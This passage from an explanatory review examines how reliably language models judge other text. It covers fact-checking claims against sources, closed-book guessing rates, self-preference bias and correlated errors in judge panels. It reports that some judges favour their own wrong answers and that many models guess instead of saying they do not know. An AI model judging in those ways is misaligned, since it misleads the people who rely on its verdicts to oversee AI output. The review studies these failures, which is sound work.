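They would also get different estimates of how often it goes wrong. On summaries of dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by 12 points and another MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11, although the two had the same balanced accuracy. When Godbole and Jia counted a whole summary as faulty if any sentence in it was, the underestimate grew to 18 points and the overestimate to 21.

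Godbole and Jia traced many of the mistakes to wording. For each claim, they measured the share of its adjacent word pairs that also occur in the document. When a false claim copied most of its wording from the document, judges often missed the small change that made it false, and in summaries and long answers they caught only about half of such claims. They also tended to flag supported claims as unsupported when the wording differed from the document's. This puts good writing at a disadvantage, since a writer who understands a source will usually paraphrase it.

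Claims that draw on distant parts of a document caused trouble for a different reason. Some judges can read only a few hundred words at once, so the software cuts the document into pieces and accepts a claim if any single piece supports it. The judge may then reject a claim that combines a fact from the first page with one from the last, because no single piece supports the whole claim. Godbole and Jia tested this by making Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B read documents in pieces. Where no single piece contained all the wording that the claim shared with the document, over 10% of verdicts switched from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. Switches from unsupported to supported stayed below 5%. Current models can read far longer documents, so this problem should be easier to avoid now.

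Wording has remained a problem for longer. In Hobbs and Hinson's results, the decision model misses errors most often in news summaries that are mostly right but contain one wrong detail, such as a time or a quantity. GauntletScore catches more of these errors, but it rejects 35% of the supported claims in AggreFact-XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries that paraphrase heavily.

Newer models also differ in how they treat incomplete evidence. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) gave models 565 scientific claims, each paired with the abstract of a cited paper, and asked whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it, or contained too little information to tell. GPT-5.4 tended to withhold judgment when the abstract was even slightly incomplete, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to decide anyway. The much older GPT-4 was the most even-handed, correctly classifying 81% of the supported claims, 86%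 of the contradicted ones and 74% of those the abstract could not settle.

The worst detection rates come from a task in which no document states the answer. In *Beyond Consensus*, the paper behind AICET's correction method, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils. Human experts marked each comment as valid or invalid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong fix or refer to code the pupil never wrote. Fourteen models then judged the comments. Most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

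Raw agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge catches invalid comments, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A program that accepted every comment would be right 92.5% of the time, while a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones would be right 90.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but its raw agreement works out to even lower, about 82%, because it accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

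Jain and colleagues studied a single task with models released up to mid-2025, so the 25% figure may not hold for auditing in general. Judges on LLM-AggreFact do much better, probably because they can compare a claim with a text. To check a comment on a program, the judge must work out what the pupil meant the code to do, what it actually does, and whether the suggested change would fix it. An auditor has a similar task when a claim follows from its source only after a calculation or several steps of reasoning.

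### The same judge with and without the source

Researchers seldom measure how much a source helps a judge, though they often assume that it does. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the effect by keeping the judge and its instructions the same and changing only the material it received.

In one case from RAGTruth, a user asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a home. The system looked up three passages and replied that they gave too little information to answer. But one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500. A judge read the reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. The reply was cautious, and its wording did not reveal the error. The judge flagged it once it had the passages.

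For the main comparison, Kumar and colleagues gave 100 claims from each of the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets to three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The judges' balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the document. The document added about 20 percentage points, while the choice of judge changed the score by about two, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash. Much of the improvement came from the judges wrongly flagging fewer supported claims, 15% instead of 43%.

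LLM-AggreFact includes claims about particular meetings and interviews, and a judge can't work out from general knowledge what somebody said there. The low scores without a document therefore show how badly a judge does on private or obscure facts, not that the models have almost no knowledge. The gap between scores with and without a document should be smaller for well-known facts.

#### A reference answer in place of the source

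Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question, which is easier to give the judge than a long source. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on FRANK, a set of machine-written news summaries in which people have marked the false sentences. The reference was a good human-written summary of the same article.

| What the judge had besides the summary | False sentences caught | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
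|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without an article, the judge flagged nearly everything. Jain and colleagues found the opposite, and the instructions may partly explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a list of kinds of error to look for, ran it three times, and counted a sentence as flagged if the judge objected to it in any run. Model judges do not seem to be inherently lenient or severe.

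Giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article removed most of the benefit of providing the article. Good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so a sentence that the article supports can look unsupported if the reference omits that fact. The judge seems to have relied on the reference instead of checking the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they did not test that explanation.

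When a question has only one right answer, the reference helps. On short factual questions from the HaluEval set, the judge scored 0.645 with neither a source nor a reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage over the source is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

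#### How much of the source, and which source

A judge may need very little of the source. On RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 91% of the marked errors with those sentences and 93% with the whole source, though with slightly more false alarms. Requiring it to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint cut false alarms by about a seventh and barely changed the number of errors it found. Asking it to restate a long source before judging made it less accurate.

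The judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer when it received passages meant for a different question, compared with 12.4 when it had no passages and 7.5 when it had the right ones. Retrieving a plausible but irrelevant page may therefore be worse than retrieving nothing.

Even giving the judge the right source does not always help much. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. For translations from English into two other languages, the judge found fewer errors with the original than without it.

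#### Where the predictions failed

Kumar and colleagues based their expectations on cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. They treated a judge as a regulator, like a thermostat, that cannot correct what it cannot sense. From this they derived 83 testable predictions, which they wrote down before running the relevant experiments, and they tested 81. Only 32 met the standard they had set in advance, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The predicted broad differences between judges with and without the source mostly held up, but the predictions from information theory about which individual items would benefit failed. For those with an explicit failure condition, the required correlations were 0.15 to 0.30, and the observed ones were between −0.10 and 0.02. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the source matters, but they give little support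 to the theory about why. The team kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they were written.

One of the larger effects depends on how the researchers scored it. On RAGTruth, the source raised the share of marked errors that the judge found from 65% to 91% when a small language model decided which complaint referred to which error. When the researchers instead matched complaints to errors by the words they quoted, the share went from 95% to 92%. The LLM-AggreFact comparison needs no such matching, which makes it the safer result. (The team also found that revising an answer on the advice of a judge that lacked the source could make the answer worse.)

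### Judging from memory

When no source is available, a judge has to rely on what it knows. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on business and finance questions and found that they tend to grade answers to a question better when they can answer it themselves. A question that is hard for the writer is often hard for the judge too, so a judge tends to fail where its user most needs help. The paper also found that a weaker judge given good human-written reference answers could outperform a stronger judge given model-written ones.

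Even human-written references have limits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that have only a reference mark down acceptable answers it leaves out. Averaging several judges does not help because they all have the same incomplete reference.

A judge can also use its own belief as a reference. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a judge without the source flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They had expected the question to help. They attribute the increase to the judge forming its own answer to the question and then objecting to any other. The instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions, so this explanation is tentative.

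A closed-book judge would do less harm if it admitted when it did not know. Models differ widely in how often they do this when answering questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a test of 6,000 questions in six subject areas that penalises wrong guesses. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It published the following rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

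| Model | Setting | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 4% |

These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answered 60% of all questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 24% of the total. The rates also don't measure judging directly, but a model that guesses when asked for a fact will probably also guess when asked whether a claim is true, especially if it can only reply "true" or "false". Anyone who has to use a closed-book judge should at least let it answer that it cannot tell, and check how often it does.

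A model with a low guessing rate can still be unfaithful to a source, since faithfulness is a separate ability. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 table from the company Vectara, in which Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 12.1% when summarising documents, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Mentioning a false claim and making one

A capable judge with all the right facts can still mislead a researcher if its instructions describe the wrong thing. This happened in a study of teams of three AI agents planning a trip together. Carson Rodrigues reported in June 2026 that errors spread when the agents could read each other's messages, but later withdrew that conclusion in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026).

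The experiment deliberately gave the booking agent a wrong destination. A judge then compared every agent's output with six true facts about the trip and flagged any statement incompatible with them. In a revised version of the study, letting the agents read each other's full messages raised the average share of facts flagged from 0.289 to 0.554. The booking agent's mistake appeared to have spread to the other agents.

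But the teammates were often pointing out the mistake. In Rodrigues's example, a planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task calls for Barcelona. The judge flagged that sentence because it contains the wrong city, even though the planner had the destination right. Agents that read more of each other's messages have more mistakes to report, so the false alarms were concentrated in the condition Rodrigues was testing.

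To correct this, Rodrigues had three judges from different companies re-read 1,832 outputs and separate an agent's own errors from those it attributed to someone else. Sharing messages still raised the rate by 0.20 when both kinds counted, but when only the agent's own errors counted, the change was −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Of 50 teammate outputs that could have picked up the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source, and the other gave the right destination. The same three judges reproduced the original mistake when Rodrigues used the old scoring method, so better judges would not have prevented it.

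The new result is also uncertain, because it rests on ten trials with full message-sharing and no human labels yet confirm the judges' readings. With a different model playing the agents, two of 40 teammate outputs did adopt the wrong destination. In a later set of trials, the agents' own errors fell slightly with message-sharing when Rodrigues counted only errors that two judges agreed on, but rose slightly when one judge was enough.

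Auditors of ordinary text have the same problem. An article may quote a false statement in order to rebut it, and a step that splits the article into separate claims can easily drop the words "the minister wrongly said". The auditor then flags a claim that the article never made. The instructions need to specify whether the auditor is checking that the minister made the statement or that the statement is true, and each claim has to keep enough of its original sentence to show whether the article is asserting it or quoting it.

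## Do models favour their own output?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good or better output by others. Output counts as the judge's own if the same underlying model wrote it, usually in reply to a separate query that the judge cannot see. Self-preference can distort any comparison in which a model judges its own output against that of other models. It could also make a model too lenient when it audits text it wrote.

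A judge that often picks its own answers may be judging well, because its answers may be better than its rivals'. Counting how often it picks them is therefore not enough to show that it favours its own output.

### Merit, error and authorship

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is right.

| | Pairs | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's |
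|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answer is right | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Rival's answer is right | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The judge picks its own answer in 80% of pairs, but its answer is right in only 70% of all pairs. The 10-point excess is the judge's 12 undeserved wins minus the 2 wins it wrongly gave to the rival. If it had wrongly given the rival 12 wins, the excess would be zero despite the judge's 12 undeserved wins. The harm is therefore easier to see in the second row alone, where the judge picks its own wrong answer in 12 of 30 pairs, or 40%.

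Much of that 40% may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. The judge got these questions wrong itself, so it would probably accept the same wrong answers from any other source. If an unrelated judge of equal skill picked the wrong answer in 35% of the same 30 pairs, authorship would account for only about 5 of the 40 points, or one or two pairs. A gap that small could easily be chance, since a 40% rate measured on 30 pairs has a standard error of about 9 points.

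All 12 mistakes are equally bad for the user, but they don't all have the same remedy. Disguising the author could remove only the 5 points. Removing the other 35 would take a judge that knows more or can see the source.

### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from the XSum and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person, both unlabelled, and was asked either which was better or which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

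The models also favoured their own summaries. When two of them judged the same pairs, their preferences for their own work added up to more than 1. If both had measured the same quality, the two preferences should have added up to exactly 1, for example 0.6 and 0.4.

To test whether self-recognition and self-preference are linked, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, after which both recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of two texts, followed the same linear trend.

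This evidence that recognition causes the preference is weaker than it looks, and the paper says that the correlation does not prove causation. The extra training taught a model to pick its own summary out of a pair, and the model may have kept doing so when the question changed from authorship to quality. A separate test with author labels gave mixed results. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. Neither showed this preference clearly on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 did not show it on either dataset.

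In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a different cause, familiarity. They started from 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' replies, and had eight of those models judge the replies too. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

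GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues measure bias as the difference between these rates. GPT-4's bias, 52 percentage points, was the highest of the eight models.

That measure makes GPT-4 look more biased than it was. In the 2,238 pairs behind these rates, people preferred GPT-4's reply 88% of the time and GPT-4 preferred it 90% of the time. Even a perfect judge could get a high bias score on such data. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people pick the better reply nine times in ten. They will prefer GPT-4's reply in 82 pairs (81 rightly and 1 by mistake) and the other reply in 18 (9 rightly and 9 by mistake). A judge that is always right will agree with them on 81 of the 82 but only 9 of the 18, for a bias score of 0.49. In the same way,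 a model whose replies usually lose would get a negative score, which may be why three of the eight models seemed to underrate their own replies.

The evidence on familiarity does not depend on that score. A text's *perplexity* measures how unpredictable it is to a model, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity and found that most judges favoured the more predictable reply, four of them more strongly than people did. Most of the judges showed this preference about equally whether or not one of the replies was their own. If that holds generally, a judge favours text that resembles its own, whoever wrote it.

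They could not test this on GPT-4, the model with the highest bias score, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. Perplexity also affected Llama 2 and Llama 3 more than it affected people, but the conversations contained none of the models' own replies, so that test did not directly measure self-preference.

### Tests with known answers

A model's disagreement with human judges is weak evidence of bias when the humans' choices are partly a matter of taste. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where a program can check each answer. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each judged their own answers against those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

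Most self-preference was justified. When exactly one answer was right and the largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, picked its own, it was correct about 97% of the time in mathematics and about 85% on the other two tasks. Models that solved more problems were also better judges.

However, when a strong model was wrong, it was more likely than a weak one to favour its own answer. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong mathematics answer over a right one 86% of the time, averaged over the seven rivals. That average is based on few cases. The rate was 100% against five rivals and about 50% against the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, which were the hardest for Qwen to beat.

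The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a judge picked its own wrong mathematics answer over a right one. Judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

| Judge | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Long-reasoning model built on the same base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
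| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 |

In the first two columns, the same model judges the same answers. The last column is a less controlled comparison, because the long-reasoning models judged their own answers and will have failed on different problems. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B's figure fell only from 48.1% to 41.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and the figure for the related long-reasoning model was 40.2%.

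Chen and colleagues separated the cases where a judge was right to prefer its own answer from those where it was wrong, but they did not test whether the wrong choices were due to authorship or ordinary error. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) did so in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured the probability that the judge gave to that answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. The judge, the question and the better answer stayed the same, so the drop in probability estimates how much authorship adds.

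A rerun of four earlier studies using this method, including those by Chen and by Panickssery, covered 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, but about half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answer.

Results vary a good deal around this average, which includes judges that gave their own bad answers less credit than other models' bad answers. Their results count as reductions of more than 100% and offset those of the judges that favour themselves. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 62%, of which 19 points remained after the correction. On the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used, however, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a probability of 47% to 49%, and other models' inferior summaries about 18 to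 23 points more.

The baseline depends on how closely the two wrong answers match. If the judge's wrong answer is better written than the substitute, the judge may prefer it for that reason. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and again using only models of similar overall ability. For summaries and other open-ended tasks, the labels of which answers were inferior also came from language models (GPT-5 for the summaries).

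### Whether better models are fairer

Roytburg and colleagues' results for the Qwen2.5 family on multiple-choice questions show why a more capable judge may make fewer mistakes without favouring its own output any less.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers tested | Probability given to own wrong answer | Part due to authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 173 | 54% | 3 points |
| 7 | 111 | 53% | 10 points |
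| 14 | 70 | 60% | 13 points |
| 32 | 66 | 68% | 17 points |
| 72 | 50 | 62% | 19 points |

The part due to authorship also grew with size in the Llama and Gemma families on these questions, but the larger models had fewer wrong answers to favour. Multiplying the second column by the third gives about 93 expected mistakes for the smallest model and 31 for the largest, though a larger share of the largest model's mistakes would be due to favouritism.

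There is no such pattern across companies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, seeing each pair in both orders. A choice of its own answer counted only if the model made it in both orders. The baseline was how often the model chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

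| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat (Meituan) | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B (Moonshot AI) | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

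Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Thirteen could reliably pick the better of two answers when the gap in quality was large. Of those, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three were roughly neutral. Yang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, although Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported that greater capability "can worsen" the bias. Self-preference can also change between versions of a model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a difference of +0.226, nearly ten times that of the earlier version in the table.

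The arithmetic does not support Yang and colleagues' claim that subtracting the baseline removes a judge's general taste in style. Each pair in the baseline can count twice, once with each answer as the one to be chosen, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever its taste. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would choose its own answer every time, against a baseline of 0.5. It would appear to have enormous self-preference, yet it would treat anyone else's long answer the same way. The results are better read as showing how favourably a judge rates its own answers compared with how GPT-5 and Gemini rate them. Those two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal.

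Neither study covers the strongest current models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. If one of these models compared its own attempt with a staff member's, the model's would therefore often be worse, and self-preference does harm in such cases. The model might also choose wrongly without any favouritism, because a judge that lacks the skill to do a task well may fail to see why someone else's work is better. Epoch's earlier tests include an example of how large the gap in quality can be. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of the group's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

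### Judges related to the writer

If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favour models that have learned to write like it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call one form of this *preference leakage*. Developers often train a small model on examples written by a large one. If the large model or a close relative later judges the small one, it may give higher marks to text that resembles its own. A test for self-preference alone would miss this, because the judge did not write the answers.

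Suppose two small models are equally good, but one was trained on text by model A and the other on text by model B. If A judges the first to be better and B the second, at least one judge is probably favouring output that resembles its own. One judge's verdict alone would not reveal this. The person running the comparison may not know to check for it, since the developer of a small model may not say where its training text came from.

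Evidence is mixed on whether models favour relatives, meaning other models from the same company. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges built on Alibaba's Qwen that handle images as well as text, and found a preference for the relative in nine of 12 pairings of different models. Twelve coin flips would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive at most. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), a small study of stories, found that judges favoured their own family only slightly. Yang and colleagues, whose 20 models included several from the same companies, acknowledge that they could not fully separate a model's preference for its relatives' output from its preference for its own.

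### What the usual remedies can fix

Hiding the author's name takes little effort and is worth doing, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 sometimes followed a false label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that labels can bias a judge in either direction. But the judges in the main experiments above were given no names, so hiding names cannot remove the preferences found there.

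Paraphrasing an answer disguises its style. Mahbub and Feng tested this by replacing words with synonyms and rewording answers to reading-comprehension questions. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to the same kind of questions, two of the three judges showed no self-preference beyond ordinary error, so paraphrasing had little favouritism to remove. For the third, Llama 4 Scout, the baseline reduced measured self-preference from 35.3 points to 6.5.

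Paraphrasing a text before auditing it may cause false alarms, because Godbole and Jia found that judges tend to flag supported claims whose wording differs from the source. It may also change what the text claims. Self-preference may be a smaller problem in auditing than in comparisons of whole answers, because decomposing a text into short claims already rewrites it to some extent and leaves less room for a recognisable style. The experiments above do not test this.

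Longer reasoning clearly reduced harmful choices in Chen and colleagues' mathematics tests, but it seems to work mainly by making the judge more accurate. When Roytburg and colleagues subtracted ordinary error, reasoning had an inconsistent effect on self-preference, which tended to rise in Qwen models. Reasoning is still useful for reducing wrong verdicts, whatever their cause.

Yang and colleagues had more success by changing the question. They asked the judge to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced measured self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four models they tried, without making the judges noticeably worse at spotting clearly better answers. Much of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, while the average reduction in the other three was less than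 20%.

Using a judge from another family is the most direct remedy for favouritism, as long as that judge did not also supply the writer's training data, but it is unlikely to do much more. In the example of 100 pairs, switching to an unrelated judge of equal skill cuts the error rate on the 30 hard questions only from 40% to 35%. A larger improvement would require a judge that gets different questions wrong, but models from different families often make the same mistakes.

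## Do several judges make independent mistakes?

Developers who run several models as a *panel*, or jury, and take the majority verdict rely on the judges making different mistakes. They lose much of the benefit if the judges have *correlated errors*, meaning they make mistakes on the same items more often than independent judges would.

### The case for panels

The mathematical case for majority votes is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, and voters make mistakes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100%. If three independent judges are each right about 80% of claims, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine judges,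 it is right 98% of the time.

The theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. Language models could be wrong more than half the time about a widely repeated falsehood, even if they are right about most other claims.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in favour of panels, which compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa.

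| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three question sets and cost about an eighth as much. It also beat each of its members on two of the sets, but its lead over the best member was at most 0.014. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its instructions. When Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725.

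All the judges were given the correct answer, so they had little opportunity to make the same factual mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a panel would do if its members had to rely on what they learned in training.

### How many votes a panel is worth

We can measure how much a panel loses to correlated errors by counting its *effective votes*, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. To derive this number, we score each judge 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. We assume that every judge's scores have the same variance, v, and call the average correlation between two judges' scores r. An r of 0 means that two judges' errors coincide only as often as chance would produce, while an r of 1 means that they make exactly the same mistakes.

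The variance of the sum of k judges' scores consists of k variances of v each and k(k − 1) covariances of rv each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average score:

v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For n independent judges, the variance of the average is v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 give n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Three judges would give 1.7 and 32 would give 2.4. As the panel grows, n approaches 1 / r, so at this correlation no panel is worth more than about 2.6 independent judges.

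The formula describes how noisy the panel's average vote is, but it can't be used to calculate how often all the judges will be wrong at once. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the average correlation does not determine that rate. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong on half of all items. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together on one item in eight. Now suppose that, out of every four items, only judge A is wrong on one, only judge B on another, only judge C on a third, and all three on the fourth. Each judge is still wrong half the time, and each pair is still wrong together on a quarter of items, so the correlation is still zero. But all three are now wrong together on one item in four.

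If every judge gets a question wrong, a vote can't produce the right answer. Chen had 67 language models attempt 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that all the judges on a panel can be wrong more often than the correlations between pairs imply.

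### Nine judges on the same 1,000 items

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was language inference, which resembles an auditor's task. The judge reads a premise and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither.

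Kohli tested the judges on 1,000 items each from MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two hypotheses. 100 people had labeled each item, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| | MNLI (main set) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
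| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy of independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel was 0.2 points better than the best single judge on the main set and worse on the other three. The 0.2-point difference could be due to chance. The last row comes from simulations in which the judges kept their individual error rates but made mistakes independently of one another.

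Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges had made independent mistakes. On the main set, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct, compared with about 99.98% expected from independent judges. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Dawid–Skene, an established method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement without knowing the right answers, lowered accuracy on the main set to 70.7%, while weighting judges by their accuracy on other items raised it to 72.2%. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between judges to set the weights, closed about a fifth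 of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI. None of these methods can reliably recover the right answer if the judges mostly make the same mistakes.

Changing the instructions made little difference either. Rewording them, reversing the order of the labels and adding some randomness to the judges' answers all left the panel with 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the number to 1.94. Repeated runs of one judge can provide even fewer effective votes than a mixed panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between such runs on one test set.

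Some of the shared errors may come from hard items. Kohli's simulations allowed for difficulty by sorting items into three levels, which explained only 6.8% of the gap on the main set. But the levels reflect how much people disagreed, and an item can be easy for people and hard for every model. Such an item would still count as evidence of correlation, and the user gets the same wrong verdict whatever the cause.

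### Do the results apply to plain factual claims?

Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so the datasets contain many debatable cases. On some of these, the "correct" label beat another by only a few votes, so choosing the runner-up was not a serious mistake. Of the 51 items on the main set that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third with the most human disagreement and only five from the third with the least.

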